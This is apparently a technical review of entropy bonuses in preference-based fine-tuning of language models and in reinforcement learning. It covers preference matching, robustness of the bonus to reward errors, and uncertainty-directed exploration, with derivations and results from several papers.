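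If the split comes from error, A is much more than 80% likely to be correct. Suppose eight of ten labelers choose A, each labeler is independently right 80% of the time, and A and B were equally likely to be correct beforehand. Each vote for A multiplies the odds that A is correct by four, and each vote for B divides them by four. The final odds are 4⁶ to 1, or 4,096 to 1, which gives A a 99.98% chance of being correct. A policy trained at α = 1 still gives A a probability of 80%, which would be the right confidence after a single vote. The near-certainty that preference matching is meant to prevent would be close to correct here.

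Slocum and colleagues concede much of this. They suggest that noise in the data may partly explain why their models perform worse at large α, because a smaller α removes random errors in roughly the way a majority vote does. They also cite earlier work that attributes much of the 37% disagreement in their dataset to random noise. The evidence from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, however, suggested that disagreement reflects real differences in taste and interpretation.

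Xiao and colleagues say that a policy needs to match preferences only on prompts that have no single correct answer. That limit is sensible, but neither paper offers a way to recognise such prompts, and both use one weight for all prompts in a training run. Even many labels on a single pair of answers cannot show whether the prompt has a single correct answer. A developer would need other information, such as whether labelers change their minds when someone points out a mistake.

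### Why the plain bonus produced gibberish

The plain bonus, without an anchor, broke one of the models Xiao and colleagues tried it on. They trained two language models from Meta, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, on a public set of about 112,000 comparisons. They judged the text by its perplexity, the inverse of the typical probability that a model gives to each token it writes. OPT-1.3B's perplexity was about 7 with an ordinary KL penalty and 2,343.56 with the bonus, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing evenly among 2,300 tokens at each step.

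Arithmetic shows why such a result is possible. OPT's vocabulary has 50,272 tokens. Suppose that at some point in an answer only one of them is sensible, and that choosing it earns g more reward than any of the others. At the best policy, it has 99% of the probability when

$$\frac{e^{g/\alpha}}{e^{g/\alpha} + 50{,}271} = 0.99, \qquad g = \alpha\,(\log 50{,}271 + \log 99) \approx 15.4\,\alpha$$

At α = 1, a lead of 15.4 corresponds to a preference of about five million to one, which no realistic number of comparisons could establish. With a lead of 3, the gap at which 95% of people prefer one answer, the sensible token has a probability of 0.04%. Even a 99% chance of a sensible token at each step is too low for long answers, because the chance of 100 in a row is then only 37%.

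Lowering α to 0.1 cuts the required lead to 1.54, which a reward model could learn from an 82% preference. But at that weight the policy also turns an 80/20 preference into near-certainty. A plain entropy bonus therefore cannot both preserve disagreement between sensible answers and suppress nonsense unless the reward model scores nonsense far lower than it would learn to from comparisons between ordinary answers. Xiao and colleagues suspect that their reward model generalises poorly to meaningless text.

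Vocabulary size does not fully explain the results. Llama-2-7B's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens lowers the required lead only to about 15.0α, yet its perplexity rose just from 5.48 to 7.15. Its training may have stopped much further from the best policy, or its reward model may have been better at detecting nonsense. Some of its output was still faulty, including one sample that repeats the word "thank" over and over, even though the bonus is meant to increase variety.

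### Limiting the bonus to plausible answers

Xiao and colleagues' remedy is to apply the full bonus only to plausible answers, meaning those to which the reference policy assigns at least a threshold probability. For these answers the regulariser is −log π, and for the rest it is an ordinary KL penalty of weight 1. The best policy is then proportional to e^r for plausible answers and to π_ref e^r for the others. Among the plausible answers, relative probabilities still match preferences exactly.

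To measure success, they sampled two answers to each test prompt and compared how the policy and the reward model divided the probability between them. Preference matching divergence is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two divisions, and zero means a perfect match. These are the results for Llama-2-7B with the reward at its original scale:

| Regulariser | Divergence | Length in tokens | Perplexity | Entropy |
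|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 2.23 | 108 | 4.82 | 1.05 |
| Conditional bonus, threshold 0.5 | 1.62 | 227 | 5.08 | 0.96 |
| Conditional bonus, threshold 0.3 | 1.57 | 254 | 5.64 | 0.79 |
| Conditional bonus, threshold 0.1 | 1.71 | 256 | 10.73 | 0.56 |

The divergence fell by about 29% at the best threshold, and the text stayed readable. But the remaining divergence, 1.57, is large. A policy that was certain of one answer would have a divergence of 0.69 if the reward model split the pair evenly. To reach 1.57, it would have to be certain of an answer to which the reward model gave a probability of only 21%.

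For OPT-1.3B, Xiao and colleagues report a larger drop in divergence, from 1.16 to 0.68, in runs where they divided the reward by 0.1. This multiplies every reward gap by ten in the target as well as in training, so a policy that matched the target perfectly would be nearly certain even where people split 80/20. With the reward at its original scale, the divergence fell from 1.17 to 0.89. Xiao and colleagues defend the rescaling by arguing that a learned reward is imperfect and may need calibrating. Random label errors could justify some rescaling, but even if 20% of labels were flipped, the correction for an 80/20 preference would be to divide its reward gap by about 0.54, not 0.1.

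The length and entropy columns suggest that the conditional bonus did not work quite as intended. Answers became more than twice as long, and at the lowest threshold they averaged 256 tokens, probably the maximum allowed. Entropy fell, although the method is supposed to raise it. Xiao and colleagues define entropy over whole answers, but values near 1 look like per-token averages when answers are this long. If so, multiplying by length gives a whole-answer entropy of about 113 nats under the KL penalty and 201 nats at a threshold of 0.3. The policy would then have obtained its bonus by writing longer answers, as expected from the earlier analysis of length, while becoming more certain of each token.

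The thresholds may explain the added certainty. Hardly any 100-token answer has a probability as high as 0.1, so the thresholds make sense only if the program applied them token by token. Suppose the reference policy gives one token a probability of 60% and divides the rest among tokens that each fall below a threshold of 0.3. If all the tokens have equal rewards, an ordinary KL penalty of weight 1 keeps the leading token at 60%. The conditional bonus gives that token a weight of 1 and the others a total weight of 0.4, which raises the leading token's probability to 71%. The guarantee of exact matching applies to whole answers, not to this token-by-token version.

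GX-Chen and colleagues draw the line by reward instead. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), picks one good answer z as an anchor and replaces the reward of every answer y above a quality threshold with

$$r(z) + \beta\big(\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$$

The last term cancels the reference policy's part of the KL penalty. This leaves a constant reward for good answers and a plain entropy bonus of weight β, so the best policy makes all good answers equally likely. With this term, many runs on the "1" or "2" task produced both numbers about equally often.

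In a test on creative questions with Qwen3-1.7B, MARA scored 1.45 on a separate reward model, compared with 1.28 for a standard algorithm. It produced 4.14 distinct kinds of answer, compared with 3.88, a difference within the margin of error. A variant with a different KL penalty did better on both measures, at 1.60 and 4.62. MARA produces variety among good answers, but it doesn't match the policy's probabilities to people's preferences. If two answers both pass the threshold and people prefer one by 80 to 20, MARA still trains the policy toward 50/50.

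### Soft Preference Learning

Slocum and colleagues call their proposal of separate weights for entropy and the anchor Soft Preference Learning. Although they describe it as reinforcement learning with a bonus, they trained their models offline, on a fixed set of comparisons, with the loss

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

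Setting α = β gives direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In theory, minimising the loss gives the same best policy as reinforcement learning with the bonus. But the policy does not learn from its own answers, so these experiments cannot show whether a bonus in the reward would stay stable during reinforcement learning or whether the policy would exploit a reward model.

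The researchers tested calibration on Mistral-7B, an open model, using two sets of multiple-choice questions. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, and MMLU covers 57 academic and professional subjects. The model had to begin its reply with a letter, and the researchers compared the probabilities it gave A, B, C and D with how often each was right. DPO made the model clearly more overconfident. Raising α relative to β lowered the expected calibration error and the Brier score, and soon made the model better calibrated than it had been before preference training. Accuracy stayed similar, and models with α slightly above β were both more accurate and better calibrated than the DPO model.

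This is good evidence that a larger entropy weight can reduce overconfidence, but weaker evidence for preference matching. The questions have correct answers, so the test compares the model's confidence with its accuracy, not with how people's opinions divide. The training labels also came from AI feedback rather than from people. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that, because each answer is a single letter, raising the sampling temperature after training can have much the same effect by flattening the next-token distribution.

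Soft Preference Learning has a clearer advantage over temperature in longer answers. Its optimal policy raises the DPO policy's probability for each whole answer to the power β/α, which keeps the ranking of answers the same. Ordinary temperature flattens each token's distribution separately and can make a string of unlikely tokens more probable than a sensible answer. In tests with a related model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, the DPO model produced strings of broken words at a temperature of 1.4, while Soft Preference Learning at α = 2β stayed mostly coherent. At α = 1.1 and β = 0.1, its quality had dropped, but the answers were still not mostly nonsense. The best results came from values of α between β and 1, so the weight that theory recommends for proportional shares was not the best in practice.

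Slocum and colleagues also measured how spreading probability affects accuracy when one answer is correct. On the easier problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions, the DPO model solved 34.2% on a single attempt. Increasing α from 0.10 to 0.11 lowered this to 24.3%. On the hardest problems, the extra variety raised the share with at least one correct solution in 128 attempts from 48.8% to 58.3%. Variety helps there because a checker can pick out the right answer, which is no use to someone who asks only once.

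In a further test, the researchers had models respond 32 times to each of 60 political statements. Soft Preference Learning made the responses more varied, but the researchers did not compare the spread of responses with the views of any population. These experiments therefore did not test proportional representation, the property that α = 1 is supposed to provide.

### Matching wordings or matching opinions

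Even a policy that matches people's preferences perfectly matches them over strings of text, while people usually care about what the text means. Suppose 80% of people prefer a suggestion of coffee to a suggestion of tea, regardless of wording. If the model knows one way to suggest coffee and ten equally good ways to suggest tea, every comparison between a coffee answer and a tea answer still splits 80/20. But at α = 1, the policy gives the coffee answer a weight of 4 and each tea answer a weight of 1, so it suggests coffee only 29% of the time.

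Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026), in *MaD-RL*, object to entropy bonuses on similar grounds, because a bonus spreads probability over tokens without specifying how much each kind of answer should get. Their method samples a group of answers to each prompt, sorts them into categories, and compares each category's share with a chosen target. It raises the reward for answers in underrepresented categories and lowers it for answers in overrepresented ones. The target does not have to be uniform, so a developer could in principle set it from survey results.

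One experiment tested the new method with a 4-billion-parameter model on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of programming problems. The model had to solve each problem while spreading its solutions over five natural languages or five programming languages. Training for correctness alone pushed the model towards Chinese on one mathematics set, Spanish on the other, and Python for programming. The new method brought each language's share of solutions close to a uniform target, but accuracy was 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points lower than with training for correctness alone. Part of this loss may come from having to use all five languages, since the model is better at some than others.

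A program can easily recognise languages, but opinions in free text would be harder to sort. The method also depends on the policy still producing every category. In some runs, a category in the target fell below 2% of answers. Once all the answers in a group belong to the same category, they all receive the same adjustment, so the reward does nothing to bring the missing category back.

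## Whether the bonus protects against errors in the reward

Another argument for the entropy bonus is that it protects a policy when the reward is wrong. The argument rests on the exact result that the policy maximising reward plus entropy also has the best worst-case reward over a certain set of altered rewards. How much this helps with noisy preferences depends on which errors the set contains.

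### From entropy to a worst case

Take a single prompt and assign any number u(y) to each answer. The exact solution at α = 1 gives the largest possible total of average u and entropy:

$$\max_{\pi}\Big[\sum_y \pi(y)\,u(y) + H(\pi)\Big] = \log\sum_y e^{u(y)}$$

The function on the right is known as log-sum-exp. No policy can exceed the maximum, so H(π) is never more than log-sum-exp minus the average of u, and the two are equal when u = log π. Therefore

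$$H(\pi) = \min_{u}\Big[\log\sum_y e^{u(y)} - \sum_y \pi(y)\,u(y)\Big]$$

In the terms of convex analysis, negative entropy is the conjugate of log-sum-exp. Now imagine an adversary who replaces the reward r with an altered reward r̃, and let u = (r − r̃)/α. Adding a constant to u leaves the bracket unchanged, so it is enough to consider cases where log-sum-exp is zero. Multiplying by α and adding the expected reward gives

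$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] + \alpha H(\pi) = \min_{\tilde r}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\tilde r] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_y \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(y)-\tilde r(y)}{\alpha}\Big) \le 1$$

The adversary has no reason to choose a sum below one, since that would only raise the altered rewards. The worst-case altered reward is r̃ = r − α log π. The equation holds for every policy, so the same policy maximises both sides.

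In the 80/20 example, the rewards are 1.386 and 0, and the best policy at α = 1 is also 80/20. The adversary's altered rewards are 1.386 − log 0.8 = 1.609 for the first answer and 0 − log 0.2 = 1.609 for the second. Since they are equal, moving probability between the answers does not raise the expected reward, and the policy's worst-case reward is 1.609. A policy that always gives the first answer and one that splits evenly both have a worst-case reward of 1.386.

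### What the theorems cover

Eysenbach and Levine proved a version of this result in 2019 for altered rewards of the form r − log q, where q is any probability distribution over actions. Their 2021 paper, *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, restates it for long sequences of actions. There, the adversary's changes to the reward are limited only on average over the situations the policy visits, so it can make large changes in a few situations and small ones elsewhere. Eysenbach and Levine stress that a policy becomes robust only when the entropy weight is relatively large.

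Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, generalised the result to any concave objective, including some used to imitate an expert. Their adversary faces a penalty rather than a hard limit, and under an entropy bonus this penalty grows exponentially as rewards fall below the originals. They also proved that the trained policy is optimal for the reward the adversary chooses. This guarantees little in the two-answer example, where the altered rewards are equal and every policy is therefore optimal.

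The worst case in that example has another odd feature, which is that both altered rewards are higher than the originals. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that this always happens with a plain entropy bonus. The original reward is not even in the set. They replace entropy with a KL penalty, which changes the condition to

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(y)-\tilde r(y)}{\beta}\Big) \le 1$$

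If the reference policy treats all answers equally, the penalty differs from an entropy bonus only by a constant, so the best policy stays the same. The altered rewards in the example both become 0.916, which is lower than the original for the first answer and higher for the second. The original reward is now in the set, and a larger weight makes the set larger. For every reward in the set, the policy is sure to earn at least

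$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

This floor is useful only for certain errors. The condition requires the adversary to offset a cut in one answer's reward with increases for other answers. If a reward model overrates one answer and scores all the others correctly, the true reward is outside the adversary's set, whatever the weight on the bonus.

The KL penalty protects against moderate errors on answers that the reference policy almost never gives. If the sum in the condition is S instead of 1, the floor drops by β log S. Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference policy gives the overrated answer one time in a million. Overrating it by 1 then lowers the floor by only 0.002, but overrating it by 2 lowers the floor by 0.62.

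A plain entropy bonus gives much weaker protection because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely beforehand. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the natural logarithm of the number of 100-token strings is about 1,082. If the policy has a whole-answer entropy of 100 nats and α = 0.1, the floor is 0.1 × (1,082 − 100) ≈ 98 reward units below the expected reward. Even near-unanimous preferences correspond to reward gaps of only a few units, so this floor is too low to be useful in practice.

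### Tests on altered rewards

Eysenbach and Levine tested both versions of their theorem. In the 2019 experiment, a program repeatedly chose among five options with noisy payoffs, and entropy-regularised learning reached the best possible worst-case reward. In the 2021 experiment, they trained policies on four simulated control tasks. Policies trained with and without the bonus both earned high ordinary rewards, but only those trained with it did well on the worst-case reward, r − log π. The average of that quantity is the expected reward plus the entropy, which is what the bonus trains a policy to maximise. The control experiment therefore confirms that the training worked, but gives little evidence about errors that arise in other ways.

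Husain and colleagues ran a more independent test. They trained policies on a corrupted reward using soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm with an entropy bonus, and scored them on the true reward. In Pendulum, where the policy has to swing a pendulum upright, they added about 5 to every reward of −5 or below, which made bad positions look better than they were. In HalfCheetah, where a simulated robot has to run, they added about 3 to every reward of zero or below.

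In both tasks, some entropy gave better true performance than none, but too much did harm, at a weight of 1 in Pendulum and 2.5 in HalfCheetah.

These results are encouraging, but the theorem does not explain them. The corrupted reward was too high in some situations and correct in the rest, so the true reward was never higher than the training reward. The theorem does not cover errors of that kind, whatever the weight of the bonus. An entropy bonus also helps a policy explore, which could account for the gain, and there were no matching runs on the uncorrupted reward to test this.

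### Whether noisy preferences fall within the set

The earlier examples of random and biased label errors show how the guarantee applies to preferences. In the first, random flips reduce the first answer's share from 80% to 68%. In the second, a confident tone raises the share of a wrong first answer from 40% to 58%. Both examples use α = 1, a reference policy that gives the two answers equal probability, and a reward of 0 for the second answer.

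| | Random errors | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| First answer's share of labels, and of the policy | 68% | 58% |
| First answer's learned reward | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| First answer's true reward | 1.39 | −0.41 |
| Sum in the condition (at most 1 to be in the set) | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| Floor on the policy's true reward | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Policy's actual true reward | 0.94 | −0.24 |

The guarantee holds for random errors but isn't needed. Flipped labels had already shrunk the reward gap, and the bonus spreads the policy's probability across the answers even more. A policy that always gave the first answer would earn 1.39 instead of 0.94. Annotators who misread or get tired do not choose their mistakes to hurt a particular policy, so planning for the worst case is more cautious than these errors require.

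With a shared bias, the policy's true reward falls below the floor. Raising α would reduce the loss slightly by moving the policy closer to an even split. But it could never make the correct answer the more likely one, because an entropy bonus flattens the reward model's ranking and cannot reverse it.

Even the favourable result depends on setting the second answer's reward to 0, which is arbitrary because the comparisons don't determine that value. If the two rewards average zero instead, the sum for random errors is 1.05 and the true reward falls just outside the set.

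The data also do not affect the size of the set, which depends only on α once the reference policy is fixed. A reward gap learned from ten votes therefore gets the same protection as one learned from a thousand.

Randomness has a clearer benefit when a person can reject an answer and ask again. Eysenbach and Levine (2019) analyse this case, assuming that the policy knows how likely each answer is to be the one the person wants. The policy that needs the fewest attempts on average gives each answer in proportion to the square root of that probability. If the chances are 80% and 20%, it gives the answers 67% and 33% of the time and needs 1.8 attempts. An 80/20 policy needs 2, and a policy that always gives the first answer never satisfies a person who wants the second. The entropy bonus produces the square-root policy if the reward is the logarithm of the probability and α = 2. The benefit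 depends on someone recognising the right answer, which labelers swayed by a confident tone may fail to do.

### The cost of hedging

The bonus can also lead a policy to a worse choice when the reward is correct. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) illustrates this with a two-step problem. The first action leads to either a good or a bad situation. In the good one, a tenth of the possible actions give a reward of 1 and the rest give −20. In the bad one, every action gives −1. The best plan is to enter the good situation and choose one of the actions that give 1.

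At α = 1, however, the bonus reverses the ranking. All actions are equally poor in the bad situation, so the policy can act at random there and collect the full entropy bonus, while in the good situation it has to concentrate on a narrow range of actions. With the later bonus included, the first step is worth −0.304 if it leads to the bad situation and −0.603 if it leads to the good one. Soft actor-critic learned to enter the bad situation. PPO, a common algorithm that the researchers ran without an entropy bonus, learned the correct plan.

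They prove that this can happen in any decision problem with a continuous range of actions. They can insert extra steps after a given situation to make the policy that maximises reward plus entropy behave there in any way they choose, without changing the policy that maximises reward alone. If they do this everywhere, the policy that maximises reward plus entropy can be as bad as the worst policy in the original problem. The proof does not show that such problems are common.

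Their experiments suggest that some practical tasks have this structure. Soft actor-critic did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle, flying a four-rotor drone and controlling a four-legged robot, all of which need precise actions at critical moments. It did better on three other tasks, including one where the policy had to find a way around a wall. Automatically adjusting the entropy weight helped soft actor-critic in some of the harder tasks, but not enough to surpass PPO.

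The two algorithms differ in more than entropy, so this comparison alone cannot show that entropy caused the difference in their behaviour. In a more informative test, the researchers had soft actor-critic also estimate each action's value without the later entropy bonus, and use that estimate whenever it differed greatly from the usual one. This largely corrected its behaviour with the vehicle and the drone. They do not propose this as a practical method, because it is unrealistic to compare the two estimates reliably when there are many possible actions.

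### An adversary that has to fit the data

A more promising approach is to let the preference data limit the adversary. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) do this in *Sail into the Headwind* with POWER, a method that trains on a fixed set of comparisons. They focus on answers that appear in few comparisons, where a poor answer can win by luck.

One constructed example has three possible answers, with true rewards between 0 and 1. A poor answer appears in only one comparison, which it may win. DPO and three related methods then have at least about a 10% chance of producing a policy whose average reward is more than 0.15 below the best available. This can happen even when the best policy is close to the reference policy.

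POWER's objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{r}\ \Big\{ L(r) + \eta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi'}[r] + \alpha H_w(\pi)\Big)\Big\}$$

Here L(r) is the Bradley–Terry loss on the comparisons, η sets the adversary's influence, and π′ is a baseline, in practice the chosen answers in the dataset. The adversary seeks a reward that scores the policy low relative to the baseline. Contradicting many comparisons would increase L(r) sharply, so the adversary can lower rewards with only a small increase in L(r) only where data are scarce.

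The last term is a weighted entropy,

$$H_w(\pi) = -\sum_y w(y)\,\pi(y\mid x)\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

with w(y) = 1/|y|, so that longer answers count for less. The protection comes mainly from the adversary. The entropy term gives the policy's part of the problem a unique solution, which lets Rashidinejad and Tian reduce the whole objective to a single training loss. That loss compares the average log-probability per token of the chosen and rejected answers, and adds a term that makes chosen answers more probable.

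POWER has a proven bound on how far its average true reward can fall below that of any policy well covered by the data. The bound shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. With ordinary entropy, the bound grows in proportion to the maximum answer length, but with the weighted version, which divides by length, it grows only with the logarithm of that maximum.

The proof sets α to 1/√N, or about 0.012 for 7,000 comparisons, far below the α = 1 of preference matching. It also assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model for the true reward, which allows for chance results in sparse data but not for a bias shared by many annotators.

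Training with POWER can make a model worse if the initial model already favours a good answer that loses its few comparisons by chance. In one constructed example, POWER's average reward ends up more than 0.2 below the best policy's.

Rashidinejad and Tian address this with dynamic labels, which start at their recorded values and gradually move towards the value at which the policy would stop changing. If a pair is rarely compared, its label reaches that value before the policy has moved far from the initial model, but the policy still learns the observed vote shares for frequently compared pairs. The proof covers a simplified model with repeated comparisons of the same pair, so it does not directly apply to language datasets, which often have one label per pair.

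They tested the methods on Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, starting from either the base model or the version trained to follow instructions. The table gives length-corrected win rates against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic test of answer quality. DPO+SFT adds to DPO a term that raises the probability of chosen answers. SimPO compares log-probabilities per token, as POWER does, but has no such term.

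| Comparisons and starting model | DPO | DPO+SFT | SimPO | POWER | POWER with dynamic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, base | 18.5% | 18.3% | 25.4% | 29.6% | 31.5% |
| HelpSteer2, instruction-trained | 40.9% | 39.9% | 43.2% | 43.5% | 47.2% |
| UltraFeedback, base | 22.5% | 19.1% | 24.4% | 23.7% | 27.0% |
| UltraFeedback, instruction-trained | 44.2% | 46.0% | 43.2% | 46.9% | 49.0% |

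POWER with dynamic labels came first in all four settings on this measure, but on Arena-Hard, a second automatic test, another method beat it in one setting, 35.8% to 34.8%. Without dynamic labels, POWER ranged from 4.2 points ahead of SimPO to 0.7 points behind it, so much of its advantage over DPO may come from averaging over tokens rather than from the adversary.

The evidence on label noise is indirect. In both settings with the instruction-trained model, a reward model rather than people chose the preferred answers, and the researchers did not vary the error rate in any of these experiments. The largest gain over DPO, 13 points, came with the base model and HelpSteer2's human ratings. But that dataset had only about 7,000 usable comparisons, compared with 61,000 in UltraFeedback, and its answers did not come from the model being trained, so the theory also predicts the most trouble from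 sparse data in this setting.

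## Whether the bonus directs exploration to what is uncertain

POWER uses a fixed set of comparisons. A developer who can still collect labels can also address scarce data by asking people about the answers whose rewards rest on the least evidence. In practice, though, people mostly compare answers that the policy has produced. If a mistaken reward stops the policy from producing an answer, nobody compares that answer again, so new labels don't correct the mistake.

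Passive exploration relies on the policy's own randomness to find new answers. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can fail badly in online DPO, which repeatedly samples two answers from the current policy, obtains a preference label and retrains. In the paper's example, there are only two possible answers, and the reference policy rarely gives the better one. With a KL penalty of weight β, there is a fixed chance that every policy in the first ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds falls at least 1/8 of a reward unit short of the best. That is about six rounds at β = 0.05 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01. The KL penalty already contains an entropy bonus of weight β, so a small bonus did not prevent the failure.

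A larger bonus makes the sampling more random, but it does not aim that randomness at the answers that most need labels.

### Equal estimates, unequal evidence

The policy that maximises reward plus entropy depends only on α and the estimated rewards, not on how many labels each estimate is based on. Suppose people compared answers A and B with the same standard answer, and A won 500 of 1,000 comparisons while B won one of two. Both have the same estimated reward, so the policy gives them equal probability at every α.

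There is much less evidence about B, whose true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 99%. One more win would move A's observed share to 50.05% and B's to 67%. A new label on B would be far more informative, but the entropy bonus does not steer the policy towards B.

Policy entropy can also be low where epistemic uncertainty is high, as when a policy puts nearly all its probability on an answer that almost nobody has judged.

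### When a few labels agree by chance

Suppose three indifferent judges each choose between two answers at random. All three choose the same answer with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 25%. When they do, the reward gap fitted to this pair alone has no upper limit, as with a single label, and an infinite gap makes the policy certain at any fixed α.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) make the same argument about the KL penalty in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If everyone prefers one answer, the optimal policy never gives the other, however large the penalty's weight β is. They add that a small sample can make a divided preference look unanimous. With a true split of 80/20, three judges all choose the majority answer 51% of the time. It is common to collect only one label per comparison, which makes every comparison look unanimous.

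Ordinary RLHF is less prone to this problem than the argument implies. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues explain that a reward model in practice underfits its data, partly because developers regularise it, so it never reaches the infinite reward gaps. DPO has no separate reward model and so lacks this protection. Their own method uses the probability of winning a comparison as the reward, which stays between 0 and 1, so the KL penalty always has some effect.

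The cap can leave the policy close to indifferent even when people clearly prefer one answer. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equal probability, and each is compared with an even mixture of both. A unanimous preference gives a reward gap of 0.5, and an 80/20 preference gives 0.3. At β = 1, the policy then gives the answer preferred by 80% a probability of only 57%. Three unanimous votes still produce the same gap as 1,000.

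The reward estimate has to take the number of votes into account to distinguish three unanimous votes from 1,000. If every true share was equally likely beforehand, three unanimous votes imply an expected share of 4/5, and 1,000 imply 1,001/1,002. The corresponding reward gaps are 1.39 and 6.9. At α = 1, the policy would give the favoured answer 80% after three votes and 99.9% after 1,000, which is sensible. But the greater caution after three votes comes from the reward estimate, and the entropy bonus only affects how the estimated gap is converted into probabilities.

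### A problem with one unknown action

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) demonstrates the weakness in a problem where the right strategy is obvious. An agent repeatedly chooses among N actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives either +2 every time or −2 every time, with equal probability, and the agent does not know which. Every other action gives slightly less than 1.

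The agent should try action 2 once. If the reward is 2, the agent should keep choosing action 2. If the reward is −2, the agent should switch to action 1 for good, having lost 3 compared with choosing action 1 from the start. The average loss is 1.5.

Soft Q-learning, a standard maximum-entropy method, chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(estimated value/α). Its estimate for action 2 is 0, the average of +2 and −2, while the other estimates are about 1. With 100 actions, it tries action 2 about once in 270 choices at α = 1 and about once in 2.2 million at α = 0.1. Raising α makes the choice more uniform, but O'Donoghue and colleagues find that the average loss still grows in proportion to the number of actions, even at the best setting.

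K-learning, which O'Donoghue had proposed in 2018, replaces the average value with

$$K = \alpha \log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp(Q/\alpha)\big]$$

where Q is the action's true value and the average runs over everything the agent considers possible. If the agent knows Q, then K equals Q. If it does not, K is higher than the average, because the exponential gives good outcomes more weight than bad ones. For action 2 at α = 0.1, K is 1.93. With 100 actions, K-learning therefore chooses action 2 with a probability of 99%, at the same α that led soft Q-learning to choose it once in 2.2 million. After one try the agent knows the value, and the extra credit disappears.

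In larger problems, K-learning approximates this credit by adding σ²/(2αn) to the estimated reward, where σ is a constant and n counts how often the agent has taken that action in that situation. An action tried twice gets 500 times the credit of one tried 1,000 times. The weight α now controls both how random the choice is and how large the credit for uncertainty is. K-learning changes α on a schedule as evidence accumulates.

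The average loss on the example problem is at most 2.2 for K-learning and 2 for Thompson sampling, an older method in which the agent draws one possible version of the world from its beliefs and acts as if it were true.

A harder test, DeepSea, has a single reward in the far corner of an N × N grid. The agent reaches it only by moving right at every step, and each move right carries a small penalty. An agent that moves at random reaches it with probability 2⁻ᴺ, or about one in a million when N is 20. K-learning and Thompson sampling performed well as the grid grew, but soft Q-learning did not. The result was the same when small neural networks replaced tables of values.

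### A separate weight for each action

K-learning uses one α for all actions at a time. Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, propose VAPOR, which gives every action in every situation its own entropy weight. With these weights at their best values, an action's bonus is

$$\sigma\sqrt{-2\log\lambda}$$

where σ measures the uncertainty about its reward and λ is the probability that the policy reaches the situation and takes the action. An ordinary entropy bonus pays −α log π whatever the uncertainty.

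The earlier answers A and B have standard errors of about 0.06 and 1.4 on the log-odds scale. If each answer has a probability of 1%, an entropy bonus with α = 1 adds 4.6 to both, while VAPOR's formula adds about 0.2 to A and 4.3 to B.

This kind of bonus conflicts with preference matching because its entropy weight shrinks as evidence accumulates, even if people still disagree. Once 1,000 people have split 80/20 between two answers, little uncertainty remains about the rewards, and a model following VAPOR's formula gives the majority answer over 99% of the time. Preference matching requires it to give that answer 80% of the time, however many people have voted.

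VAPOR also has the advantage of exploring consistently over a sequence of choices. Tarbouriech and colleagues describe a chain of L situations in which the agent can either accept a small penalty to move on or quit. The last situation gives a reward of +1 or −1 with equal chances. Soft Q-learning moves on with a probability of one half each time, so it needs on the order of 2ᴸ attempts to reach the end, while VAPOR keeps moving on and gets there in one attempt. Language models may have a similar difficulty to soft Q-learning, because they also choose step by step and an unusual answer can require many unlikely tokens in a row.

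Across 57 Atari games, VAPOR-lite, a simplified version of VAPOR, matched the peak score of an agent with a fixed entropy bonus after about two-thirds as much play. VAPOR-lite also adds the uncertainty to the reward, so the separate entropy weights may explain only part of this gain.

Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, worry that a bonus on top of a bad reward estimate still leaves the bad estimate in place. Their method blends the two:

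$$(1-u)\,r + u\,E$$

Here E is the epistemic uncertainty and u is that uncertainty as a fraction of its maximum. When u is 0.9, the reward estimate contributes a tenth of its usual amount. On Chain, a standard five-state test, the method earned an average of 3,473, compared with 3,158 for Thompson sampling and 3,078 for the same kind of planning without a bonus. Three other uncertainty bonuses earned between 3,430 and 3,465, so having an uncertainty bonus mattered much more than its exact form.

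Ma and Lee also prove that their method can fail if the agent starts out confidently wrong. It may then choose the worse of two actions indefinitely, because its low uncertainty gives it no reason to explore. A bias shared by many annotators could have a similar effect. For example, if a confident tone sways most of 1,000 labelers, the measured uncertainty is small even though the reward is wrong.

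### Simulated robots with unreliable teachers

Researchers have tested exploration together with noisy preferences mainly on simulated robots. PEBBLE (Lee et al., 2021) learns from comparisons of short clips and trains its policy with soft actor-critic, which includes an entropy bonus. Before collecting any labels, it explores to reach as many different situations as possible.

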